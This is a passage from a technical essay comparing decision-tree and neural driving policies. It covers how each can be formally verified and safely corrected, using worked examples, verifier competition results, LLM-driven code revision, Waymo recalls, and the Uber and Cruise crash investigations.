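A property can also combine two inputs. In the speed-up box, the time to collision is shortest at the corner where g = 25 and c = 5, where it is 25 / 5 = 5 seconds. The tree therefore never speeds up with less than 5 seconds to collision. If the engineer requires at least 6 seconds, that corner is a counterexample.

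This takes time proportional to the number of nodes multiplied by the number of inputs. With 19 inputs, a tree of 65 nodes, the size of the largest one Zeng and colleagues describe, takes about 1,235 small steps. Linear formulas at the leaves add little time, because they reach their highest and lowest values at corners of the box. Paleja and colleagues give the example of proving that a car never accelerates at more than 5 m/s² when a person is within 5 m.

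The boxes also show how far the inputs can change before the action does. At g = 40, c = 7 and l = 12, the example tree slows the car down. Changing c by 2 is enough to reach the speed-up box. To reach the lane-change box, g has to fall by more than 15 and l has to rise by more than 18. The action therefore stays the same as long as every input changes by less than 2. (The formula that Paleja and colleagues print uses the smallest input change needed to reach a box instead of the largest, which would give zero here. This looks like a slip and doesn't affect the running time.) Researchers call this property robustness, but a robust action can still be dangerous, since a tree that always sped up would be perfectly robust.

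Now suppose the property is that the tree never moves left when a vehicle is less than 20 m behind in the left lane. The tree has no input for this distance, so the engineer has to add one, r. No test involves r, so every box contains all values of r, and the program finds a counterexample such as g = 18, l = 42 and r = 15. This is the van from the previous section. The program finds it only if somebody thinks of adding r. If the engineer checks only properties about g, c and l, the tree can satisfy them all and still pull out in front of the van.

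### Why a network takes more work

The small network in the first section has two intermediate units, called ReLUs, that replace a negative sum with zero. A ReLU is "on" when it passes its sum along and "off" when it outputs zero. For any fixed combination of on and off units, each score is a linear formula that is easy to check, but a network can have so many combinations that checking them all is hard.

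This network doesn't have the property that the tree has. At g = 20, c = 0 and l = 10 it speeds up, with a score of 0.89 against 0.25 for slowing down. It does have a weaker property: if c and l are not negative, it never speeds up when g is 5 or less. To prove this, take the score for speeding up minus the score for changing lane, which is

−1.8h1 + 0.5h2 + 0.7.

In this range h1 is always at least 0.5, so the first unit is always on and only two cases remain. If the second unit is off, the difference is at most −1.8 × 0.5 + 0.7 = −0.2. If it is on, the difference is 0.205g − 0.21c − 0.10l − 1.05, which is at most −0.025. Changing lane always scores higher, so the car never speeds up.

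Two units have at most four on/off combinations. The neural policy that Zeng and colleagues used for comparison has 256 units, so if all of them are ReLUs, there are up to 2²⁵⁶ combinations, or about 10⁷⁷. Paleja and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. As with decision lists, this result describes only the worst case. A good verifier works much like the proof above, first calculating which units stay on or stay off throughout the range, then splitting the others into cases only when necessary.

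### Trees made to be verified

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* introduced VIPER, a method that turns a neural policy into a tree. VIPER uses trees mainly because a machine can verify them efficiently, and less because people can read them. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that VIPER's trees have too many nodes for people to do the computations themselves. The tree for the video game Pong has 769. A machine can therefore easily verify some policies that people can't read, so a deep driving tree might pass this part of the audit even if it fails the others.

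The VIPER paper measured the robustness of the Pong tree at five random moments in the game, and each measurement took under 2.9 seconds. It also trained a separate network to play Pong and checked it at the same five moments with Reluplex, a leading network verifier at the time. Four checks took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and the fifth reached the one-hour limit without finishing. The tree's results were also much more precise. A tree of 7,967 nodes, produced by an older method, took 36 to 40 seconds per moment, so the time grew roughly in proportion to the tree's size.

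Kohler and colleagues object to using verification time as a measure of interpretability, because trees and networks need very different verification software and so their times are not comparable. They are right about this, since a slow result may just reflect slow software. An engineer who needs a proof still cares how long it takes, whatever software produces it, but would use a current verifier, and Reluplex's times from 2018 are badly out of date.

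### What network verifiers can do now

Network verifiers compete every year on a common set of problems, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The problem most like a manoeuvre-level driving policy is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that help aircraft avoid each other. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five numbers that describe the situation and chooses one of five turn advisories. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, the queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. Many of the proofs took about two seconds.

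Zeng and colleagues' neural policy has slightly fewer units than an ACAS Xu network but more inputs, which can make verification harder. Current tools could probably prove some useful properties of its individual decisions. That weakens the argument for trees considerably, at least for small policies that take measured gaps and speeds as inputs.

The competition also included 50 queries about adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. Ladner and colleagues don't describe the network. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved the property in 34 queries and found counterexamples in the other 16. Two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples, so they must have contradicted the winner on at least one query, but no tool lost points. Rounding probably explains this. Computers round numbers as they calculate a network's output, so the rules gave full credit for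 a counterexample that fell short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, and didn't count it against a tool that had proved the property. A tree with single-variable tests mostly avoids this problem because it only compares stored numbers.

Verifiers also make mistakes. α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding tool. One set of problems consisted of logic puzzles rewritten as ReLU networks, so the organisers knew the right answers in advance. Four tools got all 100 right, even though such puzzles are the standard example of an NP-complete problem. A deliberately simple tool got 14 wrong. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like verifiers to produce proofs that other software can check. The table of four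 boxes is already such a proof for the example tree, and a person can check it in a minute.

For networks that process images, size alone is a poor guide to whether a tool can prove their properties. No tool proved any of the 45 properties of traffic-sign networks, which have about 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, and the winning tool found counterexamples to 36. The same tool proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

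### Code that does not divide into boxes

A language model can write any Python code, but the box method covers only a small part of Python. Suppose a driving function includes the test `gap / closing < 4`. When the closing speed is positive, this means the gap is less than four times the closing speed. The boundary is a sloping line, so the inputs that pass the test no longer form a box. The VIPER paper used Z3, a general solver that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Z3 can handle this kind of test, but a stopping distance is harder because it depends on the square of the speed.

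An engineer could keep the boxes by calculating the time to collision beforehand and giving it to the tree as another input. The program would then treat the gap, the closing speed and the time to collision as unrelated. It might report an impossible counterexample, such as a gap of 100 m, a closing speed of 1 m/s and a time to collision of 2 seconds. A successful proof would still be valid, because it would cover all the possible combinations as well as the impossible ones.

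Code that contains only simple comparisons can also be hard to verify. In a long chain of rules, as the deepest of Zeng and colleagues' trees probably is, the inputs that reach a late rule can form a huge number of boxes, one for each combination of ways in which the earlier rules can fail. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's NP-completeness result for decision lists applies to such a chain, so it has no more of a guarantee of fast verification than a network does. A modern solver would probably still handle 34 tests quickly, but Paleja and colleagues' linear-time result wouldn't explain the speed.

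Checking code with loops or stored values requires a general program verifier, which translates the code into logical conditions. If a function loops over the nearby vehicles and there are never more than seven, the verifier can replace the loop with seven copies of its body. If the function uses a value stored during an earlier call, the proof has to cover every value that could have been stored. The proof also has to cover helper functions such as `is_safe_enter`.

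The simplest solution is to restrict the language model to comparisons on a fixed list of inputs, with no loops, memory or helper functions, and to have a program reject any code that breaks these rules. This would make the trees much easier to verify, but it might also make them longer or worse at driving. Zeng and colleagues did not test this restriction.

### One decision and a whole drive

The example tree never speeds up when the gap is under 25 m or when a collision is less than 5 seconds away, but a car that follows it can still crash. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 26 m behind a lorry travelling at 15 m/s, and slow traffic keeps the left gap under 30 m. Each action changes the target speed by 5 m/s, and the car changes to the new speed at a constant rate over the next second.

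| Time | Gap | Car's speed | Closing speed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 26 m | 20 m/s | 5 m/s | Speed up |
| 1 s | 18.5 m | 25 m/s | 10 m/s | Slow down |
| 2 s | 11 m | 20 m/s | 5 m/s | Slow down, without effect |
| 3 s | 6 m | 20 m/s | 5 m/s | Slow down, without effect |
| 4 s | 1 m | 20 m/s | 5 m/s | Slow down, without effect |

The car hits the lorry 0.2 seconds later. From the third decision on, slowing down has no effect because 20 m/s is the lowest target speed in Zeng and colleagues' experiments. Slowing down from the start would have delayed the crash by only a second. To avoid the crash, the car had to move into the right lane, which this tree never uses. No proof about single decisions could have revealed this, because the minimum speed is set in the car's controls and the lorry's behaviour is in neither the tree nor the controls.

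*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) calls a proof about a network's inputs and outputs open-loop. A closed-loop proof covers the network together with the physical system it controls, and is often harder. A verifier can track every state the system might reach over a fixed number of decisions, or it can simplify the system into a limited set of states to reason about unlimited time.

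Proofs about trees require the same process. The example tree has four paths, so 30 decisions give 4³⁰ sequences of paths, or about 10¹⁸. Most of these sequences are impossible, and a solver can rule out many at once, but the proof now takes more than a single pass through the tree.

The VIPER researchers proved that a decision tree never loses a simplified game of Pong, however long it lasts. In this game, one paddle has to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. They showed that a ball starting in the top half always returns there within 40 steps, after which the same proof applies again. The tree had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in 50 test games, but the first attempt at a proof found a counterexample in which the ball started near the edge of the screen and the paddle swung back and forth and missed it. The proof succeeded after the researchers added one test at the top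 of the tree. Each run of the verifier took under 5 seconds.

This is the best evidence here that verifying a tree can find a fault that testing has missed. The verification required an exact model of how the ball moves. The researchers had no such model for the original Atari version of Pong, so they could check only robustness. Their cart-pole proof covers only the first ten steps and uses simplified equations of motion.

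Other drivers are much less predictable than a ball. A proof has to assume limits on their behavior, such as how hard the car in front can brake, because no policy would be provably safe if they could do anything. If those limits are too narrow, the proof leaves out situations that happen on real roads.

Work on neural driving controllers has the same difficulty. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a method for verifying such systems. One of its test problems is a cruise controller following a car that brakes abruptly. The controller's network has only 100 ReLUs, in five layers of 20, and the verifier also needs equations for how the two cars move.

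In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) used highway-env, the same simulator as Zeng and colleagues. They wrote a formal model of a car on a motorway and proved that it never collides, however long the trip, even when reaction times and braking forces vary. The model covers a single lane with cars ahead or behind, so the proof doesn't apply to lane changes. When they used the model to check a neural controller, they found that the written specification and the simulator were inconsistent. After trying to fix this, they found numerous counterexamples, which they attribute to problems in the training environment. Similar problems could affect a tree tested in the same simulator, even if the tree is readable.

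### Choosing what to prove

Someone still has to decide which properties the policy should have. Kohler and colleagues say that designing queries to cover every risk is an open problem. In their experiment, they generated 500 random queries for each task, which is a reasonable way to measure a verifier's speed but doesn't show that a policy is safe. The capture-the-flag experiments in the previous section also suggest that people are poor judges of whether a formal specification rules out every bad outcome.

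An engineer would naturally take the properties to prove from the tactic that the language model turned into code, but the tactic may be wrong. The invented `on_step` function in the second section reacts when the gap is under 25 m and the closing speed is over 3 m/s, as the tactic requires. A verifier could easily prove that the function never carries on when both conditions hold. The car would still drive into a vehicle 5 m ahead at a closing speed of 2 m/s. To catch this, the engineer would need a property that doesn't come from the tactic, such as that the car never carries on with less than 4 seconds to collision.

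## Correcting a policy and knowing what else changed

Correctability is how reliably a person can change one behaviour of a driving policy without harming its other behaviours. When a crash, a proof or a careful reader exposes a fault, the person has to find its cause and remove it without side effects. Readable code makes the cause easier to find, as it did when the LangProp researchers found the rule that kept their stopped cars from moving. Avoiding side effects is harder, even in a tree with only three tests.

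### An edit to the small tree

Suppose an engineer thinks that the small tree from the first section lets the car get too close to the one ahead, and raises the gap threshold from 25 m to 40 m:

```
if g < 40:
    if l > 30:   change to the left lane
    else:        slow down
else:
    if c > 5:    slow down
    else:        speed up
```

The car now changes lane in some situations where it used to slow down, even though reacting 15 m earlier looks more cautious. For example, when g = 30, c = 8 and l = 35, the old tree slows the car down because the closing speed is over 5 m/s. The new tree doesn't check the closing speed at this distance, only whether the left gap is over 30 m, so the car changes lane. Since the tree has no test for vehicles behind, the car can pull out in front of a fast van in more situations than before.

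The edit affects only gaps from 25 m up to 40 m, where there are four cases:

| Closing speed | Left gap | Old action | New action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 5 m/s | Over 30 m | Slow down | Change to the left lane |
| Over 5 m/s | 30 m or less | Slow down | Slow down |
| 5 m/s or less | Over 30 m | Speed up | Change to the left lane |
| 5 m/s or less | 30 m or less | Speed up | Slow down |

The engineer probably meant to change only the last row. A better edit leaves the first threshold at 25 m and changes the closing-speed test to `c > 5 or g < 40`. The car then slows down in every case where it used to speed up at these distances, and makes no new lane changes. This edit also has a side effect, because the car will slow down when it is 39 m behind a vehicle that is pulling away.

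Neither edit would prevent the lorry crash described in the previous section, where slowing down could only delay the collision. But the trace of that crash starts with the car speeding up, so an engineer could easily blame the acceleration rule and change the wrong part of the tree.

### When the language model rewrites everything

In the system that Zeng and colleagues built, an expert's edit to a tactic reaches the car only through the Coder. The Coder's prompt requires a complete `on_step` function and includes the instruction "NEVER only provide the refined part", because the simulator needs a whole function to run. With every repair, however small, the language model could therefore change a threshold, reorder two rules or drop an exception elsewhere.

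The Coder receives the previous code, and a good language model will probably copy most of it, but a reviewer can't assume that it copied everything. The prompt describes all the previous code as code "which needs improvement" and doesn't mark any part as correct. The tactics can change as well, because the Planner may add to the old list or try something new. Language models also quite often put back lines they deleted several revisions earlier, as the evidence on program growth showed.

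An expert can bypass the Coder by editing the Python by hand, but the next time the loop runs, the Coder may overwrite that change along with the rest of the code. The edit also leaves the tactic out of date. If the car then crashes, the Summarizer will compare the old tactic with code that no longer follows it, and could well attribute the crash to the expert's correction.

### Checking what survived a revision

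Programmers usually compare two versions of a program by listing the lines that differ. For the edit above, the list shows the one changed number but not the new lane changes, so a reviewer also needs to compare how the two versions drive.

If every test in a tree compares one input with a fixed number, a computer can find exactly which inputs lead to a different action after an edit. It compares each box of inputs in the old tree with each box in the new one and reports the overlaps where the actions differ. Two trees with 33 boxes each have at most 1,089 overlaps. For more complicated code, an engineer can specify the region that the edit was supposed to affect and use a solver to check whether the old and new versions ever produce different actions outside it. If the intended region is "gap from 25 m up to 40 m and closing speed of 5 m/s or less", the solver could return g = 30, c = 8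 and l = 35, which is outside the region because the closing speed c is above 5 m/s.

Regression tests are a quicker check. The engineer stores situations that the policy handled well and runs every new version on them. ADRD's trees are fast enough that they could process a million stored observations in about a second. Testing whole drives takes longer, and the traffic has to start the same way each time for a fair comparison. Regression tests detect problems only in the stored situations. If the engineer records the old version's actions as the right answers, a new version that corrects one of the old faults will fail the test.

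A third option is to lock part of the policy so that the language model can't rewrite it. Earlier, the difficulty with a separate lane-safety function was that a new rule could return LANE_LEFT without calling it. The engineer can avoid this by putting the check outside the function:

```
action = on_step(obs)
if action == LANE_LEFT and not left_lane_safe(obs):
    action = SLOWER
```

Whatever the Coder writes, the car now changes to the left lane only when the locked check allows it. A second check would do the same for the right lane. Slowing down does not always work as the replacement action, because it has no effect at the lowest speed. The Summarizer also needs a description of the check, or it will attribute a blocked lane change to the wrong code.

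ADRD could adopt all of these measures without much work. Zeng and colleagues describe none of them, and their driving metric, the average time before a crash, could rise even if a revision broke something that used to work.

### People who edited a tree themselves

In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when people can edit a computer partner's policy. They recruited 50 people to play a cooking game in two virtual kitchens. In one kitchen, a barrier forced the partners to pass items to each other. In the other, they could work separately but earned more if they combined ingredients.

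Each person played four rounds per kitchen. Between rounds, ten people could edit their partner's tree in a graphical editor, adding or removing tests and changing the actions, up to a depth of four. Another ten had a partner that retrained for five minutes between rounds, after which they saw its new tree. Ten saw a tree that never changed, and ten played with the same tree without seeing it. The last ten had a neural-network partner with a fixed policy.

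In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, people who could edit the tree scored significantly higher than those who could only look at it, and improved over the four rounds. Seeing the tree without being able to edit it gave no measurable benefit. This is the best support in these studies for the idea that ordinary users can correct a readable policy. But in the kitchen with the barrier, no group improved significantly, and the editors' scores dropped after the first round before recovering. Their early changes may have made the partner worse, although Paleja and colleagues think the teams were still working out a strategy.

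The neural partner did significantly better than the edited trees in the kitchen with the barrier, but its advantage in the other kitchen was not significant. It was already better before the experiment, averaging 295 points in simulated play in the optional kitchen, compared with 171 for the tree. A simple hand-written strategy scored 408, so there was a lot left to improve. Helpful edits are also easier to find when the original tree is this weak.

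The trees started with only two or three leaves, and some people still had trouble. Ratings of the editor's usability averaged 58 with a standard deviation of 28, so opinions varied widely. In the optional kitchen, people who already knew about decision trees improved more, which is encouraging for experts. However, the researchers measured the team's score, not whether each edit did what the person intended. Players who made a bad edit lost some soup and could try again in the next round, but someone who edits a driving policy has to find the side effects before the car is on the road.

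### Coding agents that revise driving code

Increasingly, an AI will make the edit and a person will, at best, review it. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrected a driving system this way without changing the weights of its neural networks. In this system, a neural driving model does part of the driving, and a small vision-language model proposes tasks such as passing an obstacle. The rest is ordinary code, including "skills" that plan particular manoeuvres and coordination rules that decide whether the driving model or a skill controls the steering and the speed.

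Coding agents based on GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 read records of the system's test drives in the CARLA simulator. These records link what the system observed to the commands it applied and the resulting motion. The agents found a requirement the system had failed to meet, revised the code and checked the new behaviour. The researchers developed three successive versions, each on a different set of routes.

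One revision concerned a car that partly blocked the lane just before a junction. The system could start crossing the junction before it had passed the blocking car, and the crossing task then reserved the controls needed to get around it. The agents changed the condition for starting the crossing task so that it waits if there is room to finish passing the blocking car before the junction. The new condition applies only if the self-driving car is going straight ahead and has a recent measurement of where the blocking car ends, among other requirements. An edit this narrow is less likely to have side effects than a change to a threshold at the top of a tree.

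Huang and colleagues tested the system on 36 routes that were not used for the revisions. The driving score combines the distance completed with penalties for crashes and traffic violations. With the driving model AutoMoT, the score rose from 25 for the network alone to 36, 44 and 52 with the three versions. The first 11 points came from adding the whole system of skills and extra perception, so only the rise from 36 to 52 measures the later revisions. With a second driving model, SimLingo, the score rose from 22 to 36, 39 and 47, although the agents had developed the code using AutoMoT. An advantage of putting corrections in code is therefore that they can survive when engineers replace the network.

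The evidence on side effects is less complete. The development routes included some that the system already handled well, as regression tests. In the first benchmark, AutoMoT alone and the full system each succeeded on 129 of the 138 routes kept out of development. The equal totals are reassuring, but the nine failures may be on different routes, in which case the full system fixed some routes and failed on as many others that AutoMoT alone had completed. Crossings and merges also share one planner, so any correction or mistake in it affects both manoeuvres.

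Huang and colleagues don't mention anyone reviewing the revisions, or say how large the code became. The code is also more complex than a small decision tree. One skill searches over positions and speeds for the next 8 seconds, and nobody could trace that search by hand. Their results are good evidence that AI can correct driving code when it has detailed records and a way to test its changes, but they provide little evidence about whether a person could do the same or would notice a bad revision.

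### Correcting a neural policy

The small network in the first section shows why engineers rarely edit weights by hand. To stop it braking unnecessarily on an open road, an engineer could raise the constant in the speed-up formula from 0.8 to 1.1. This brings the speed-up score to 1.41, just above the slow-down score. But the edit also changes what the network does when a car is 28 m ahead, the distance is closing at 6 m/s and the left gap is 10 m. It used to slow down in this case, and now it speeds up towards a car it would reach in under 5 seconds.

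This happens because both situations give h1 = 0 and h2 = 3.1, so the network computes the same three scores for each. Changing the nine numbers in the score formulas can't give the two situations different scores. To do that, the engineer would have to change the first two sums, which affect every decision the network makes. In the tree, the two situations are on different paths, so the engineer can edit one path without affecting the other.

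Engineers normally correct a network by adding the failures to its training data, along with plenty of ordinary driving, and training it again. Fine-tuning takes less computation because it continues from the current weights, usually with a smaller set of new examples. If nearly all of these examples are failures, the network can lose behaviour that it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Regression tests work as well on a network as on a tree. Comparing two networks exactly is much harder than comparing two trees, because the verifier has to analyse both networks at once and retraining may have shifted every score slightly.

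Retraining has an advantage over editing rules, because nobody has to write the correction as a rule. An engineer can collect a hundred recordings of cars cutting in, and the network may learn a pattern from them that would take many thresholds to describe. It may also drive better in similar scenes that nobody recorded. To correct a tree, a person or a language model has to work out the exact condition, and the engineer who edited the small tree got the condition wrong even though it involved only one number.

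Engineers can also leave the network unchanged and add a rule-based safety filter that blocks dangerous commands. This limits side effects to situations where the filter acts, and a person can read the filter. But a filter may correct little. Huang and colleagues tested one on 62 routes, 18 of which they had chosen partly because AutoMoT drove them badly. AutoMoT succeeded on 39 routes alone and on 41 with the filter and extra perception, but that version still had 17 collisions with other vehicles. When the skills and coordination rules were added too, the system succeeded on 60 routes and hit no vehicles. The filter could restrict speed or brake but couldn't plan a way round an obstacle, so one with more options might do better.

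### Waymo's corrections

Waymo's recall documents show the order in which the company restricted its passenger-carrying cars, changed their software and found further problems. They don't show whether a readable decision tree would have been easier to correct, because Waymo's cars don't run on one and the documents rarely identify the component at fault.

In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo reported that six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It attributed these events to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards,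 failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. A software update improved recognition of construction zones, changed the priorities and made the cars slow down if they might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight similar incidents in closed lanes that autumn, between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) adds that nobody reported a collision or injury from these events and that Waymo was still working on a remedy. The June update addressed construction zones but did not keep the cars out of them in October. It may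 still have prevented many other incidents, and the autumn ones may have had a different cause.

In each case Waymo could restrict its cars before it had a software remedy. It did the same after an empty car met a flooded stretch of road on 20 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected the water and slowed but did not stop. That day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from roads at risk of flooding while it developed a final remedy. Such a restriction has a predictable effect even if nobody has located the fault. It would work equally well for a car driven by a decision tree, but the company loses the trips it can no longer offer.

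Waymo's school-bus recall is a more detailed example of a side effect. The cars had features to stop them blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these features caused no trouble around stopped buses until a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then wrongly determined that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and finished sending out a correction on 17 November. A week later, NHTSA asked Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

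In November 2026 the regulator began to examine whether Waymo's remedy had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. Those violations could have other causes, since a car can pass a school bus for reasons unrelated to priority vehicles.

The August release would be a problem for a readable tree too. The features that misfired were already there before the release and went wrong when the predictions changed, though Waymo's recall report doesn't say whether rules or neural networks control them. Suppose a tree contains the test "if the car is blocking a bus, move forward". If engineers replace the software that decides whether the car is blocking a bus, comparing the old and new versions of the tree will show no difference, yet the car may behave differently at the next bus stop. The engineers therefore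 have to repeat the tree's closed-loop tests whenever they change the software that supplies its inputs.

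## What can be checked in the neural parts of a driving system

The trees that Zeng and colleagues tested get their inputs straight from the simulator, so every gap and speed is exact. A real car has to estimate these values from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), usually with the help of neural networks.

Suppose a car is driven by the small tree from the first section. The car ahead is really 23 m away, the closing speed is 4 m/s and the left gap is 20 m, so the car should slow down. If the perception software puts the car ahead at 26 m, the tree checks the closing speed instead, and because that is under 5 m/s, the car speeds up. The 3 m error reverses the action even though the car is following the rule the expert approved.

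Closing speed can be even more sensitive if the car works it out from two measurements of the gap. Suppose the gap really shrinks from 43 m to 40 m in half a second, which is 6 m/s, so the tree should slow the car down. If the second measurement is 1 m too long, the closing speed comes out at 4 m/s and the car speeds up. (Radar can measure speed directly, which avoids this particular problem.)

A readable tree lets an expert calculate how accurate the measurements need to be. If the error in the measured gap never exceeds 3 m, a threshold of 28 m guarantees that the tree never treats a true gap under 25 m as a longer one, though raising the threshold has the side effects described in the previous section. But no margin protects against the perception software missing a car completely. The measured gap is then the distance to the next vehicle the software detects, perhaps 100 m away, and the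 tree speeds up.

Perception is in one respect easier to check than driving. The gap between two cars has a correct value that engineers can measure with better instruments, whereas two good drivers may disagree about whether to overtake. But a low average error is not enough to show that perception is safe, because in the two best-documented failures of this kind, brief errors in an unusual scene made reasonable-looking rules dangerous.

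### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her from then on, without ever correctly predicting her path. The investigators could state the relevant rules in plain language. In paraphrase:

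- If an object's class changes, predict its path without using its earlier positions.
- If its class is "other", assume that it is standing still, and ignore it unless it is directly in the car's path.
- Do not assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk intends to cross.
- If preventing a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or a sharper onset of braking than the software allows, hold off for one second.
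- If the permitted braking still can't prevent the collision after that second, sound an alert and slow down gradually.

The car's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and it kept changing its answer:

| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
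| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

She was walking from the median towards the car's lane. Each time the software changed how it classified her, it discarded the evidence of that movement. Whenever it kept the same classification briefly, it assumed that she would travel along her lane, as a car or a cyclist normally does.

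A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car had time to stop. At 2.6 seconds before the impact, it was about 48 m away, travelling at nearly 20 m/s, and needed about 42 m to stop within the software's braking limits. When the software recognised an emergency at 1.2 seconds, the car had only a little over 20 m left, and the one-second wait used up most of that distance. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's estimate that its revised software would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact.

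An auditor who read these rules before the crash might not have objected to the first. If an object turns out to be a bicycle and not a car, it makes some sense to start the prediction again. The rule becomes dangerous when the class changes several times in about a second, and nobody could learn that from the rule. The one-second wait looks bad, but Uber chose it deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It relied on the human operator to step in. The operator was streaming a television show, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

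The investigators learned all this after the death, from data Uber supplied. By then, Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to brake as hard as permitted even when braking can only reduce the force of the impact. Both corrections are easy to state, which is an advantage of explicit rules.

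### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The car hit her at about 30 km/h, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on for about 6 m with her underneath. Cruise (2024) released a law firm's review of what the company had told regulators and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise paid for both, but Exponent's account of the dragging is unflattering to the company.

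Exponent found that the car's response to a collision depended partly on where the impact was. After a frontal impact, the car should make an emergency stop. After a side impact, it should come to rest in the outermost lane, away from traffic. Leaving out many other conditions, the rule looks like this:

```
if impact is at the front:            stop and stay
elif already in the outermost lane:   stay
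else:                                 pull over
```

Either test would have kept the car where it was if its input had been correct, but both inputs were wrong. Just before the impact, the lidar units that the collision software relied on could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software placed her at the side of the car instead of in front. The car was also already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the software didn't classify this as a place to stop. The car pulled forward at up to 12 km/h until another piece of software detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others and triggered an immediate stop.

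The software had also stopped consistently classifying the woman as a pedestrian, but this time it didn't matter, because Cruise's collision rules treated anything that wasn't a motor vehicle or other large object as a person. The designers had not planned well enough for errors in an object's position.

This suggests that experts can audit explicit rules before a crash by asking, for each input, what the car would do if that input were wrong. In the three lines above, mistaking a frontal impact for a side impact can change "stay" to "pull over", and the car might then drag someone. An expert can notice this without knowing how the perception software works, and could then require the car to stay put until it has ruled out that someone is underneath. Exponent points out that an attentive human driver would have noticed some sort of impact and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

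As in Tempe, the diagnosis came after the crash. Exponent's engineers went through the recorded data frame by frame and interviewed Cruise's staff. Much of the detail about the collision rules is blacked out in the public version of their report, so outsiders can restate the diagnosis but can't check the thresholds.

### Testing a neural policy from the outside

When a neural network also chooses the manoeuvre, investigators may have no rule to quote, even after a crash. Running the network is the most dependable way to find out what it does. If it fails in 1% of scenes of a certain kind, it has about a 5% chance of passing all of 300 randomly chosen ones, so 300 passes are good evidence that the failure rate for that kind of scene is under 1%. This result doesn't show how the network handles a kind of scene that nobody included in the test, such as a woman pushing a bicycle across an unmarked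 stretch of road at night.

The paired tests described earlier can show whether a particular object matters. This is easy in highway-env, where a vehicle is one row in a table. With cameras, the object and any other sign of it must be removed from every image. Manalu and colleagues did this for three driving models that write out their reasoning. They took the object listed as important in a model's reasoning, traced its outline through all the frames from every camera that showed it, and erased it with an image-editing network. This network also removes shadows and reflections, and five people rated its results 4.61 out of 5 on average. The researchers still rejected some scenes, such as those where the glare of a tail light remained after the vehicle was erased. They then reran the model on the edited images.

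If the planned path stays the same, the object probably had no effect on it. This tests the policy directly, and the only other model it relies on is the image editor. But each test covers one object in one scene, and each scene takes a good deal of work.

### Heat maps

A saliency map is quicker. For a camera image, it highlights the pixels that most influenced the network's output, often by measuring how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly.

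The small network in the first section has only three inputs, so its "map" is three numbers. With a gap of 18 m, a closing speed of 3 m/s and a left gap of 42 m, it changes lane, and its score for that is 1.06 higher than its score for slowing down. A small increase in each input changes this lead by:

- −0.135 per metre of gap ahead
- −0.09 per m/s of closing speed
- +0.063 per metre of left gap

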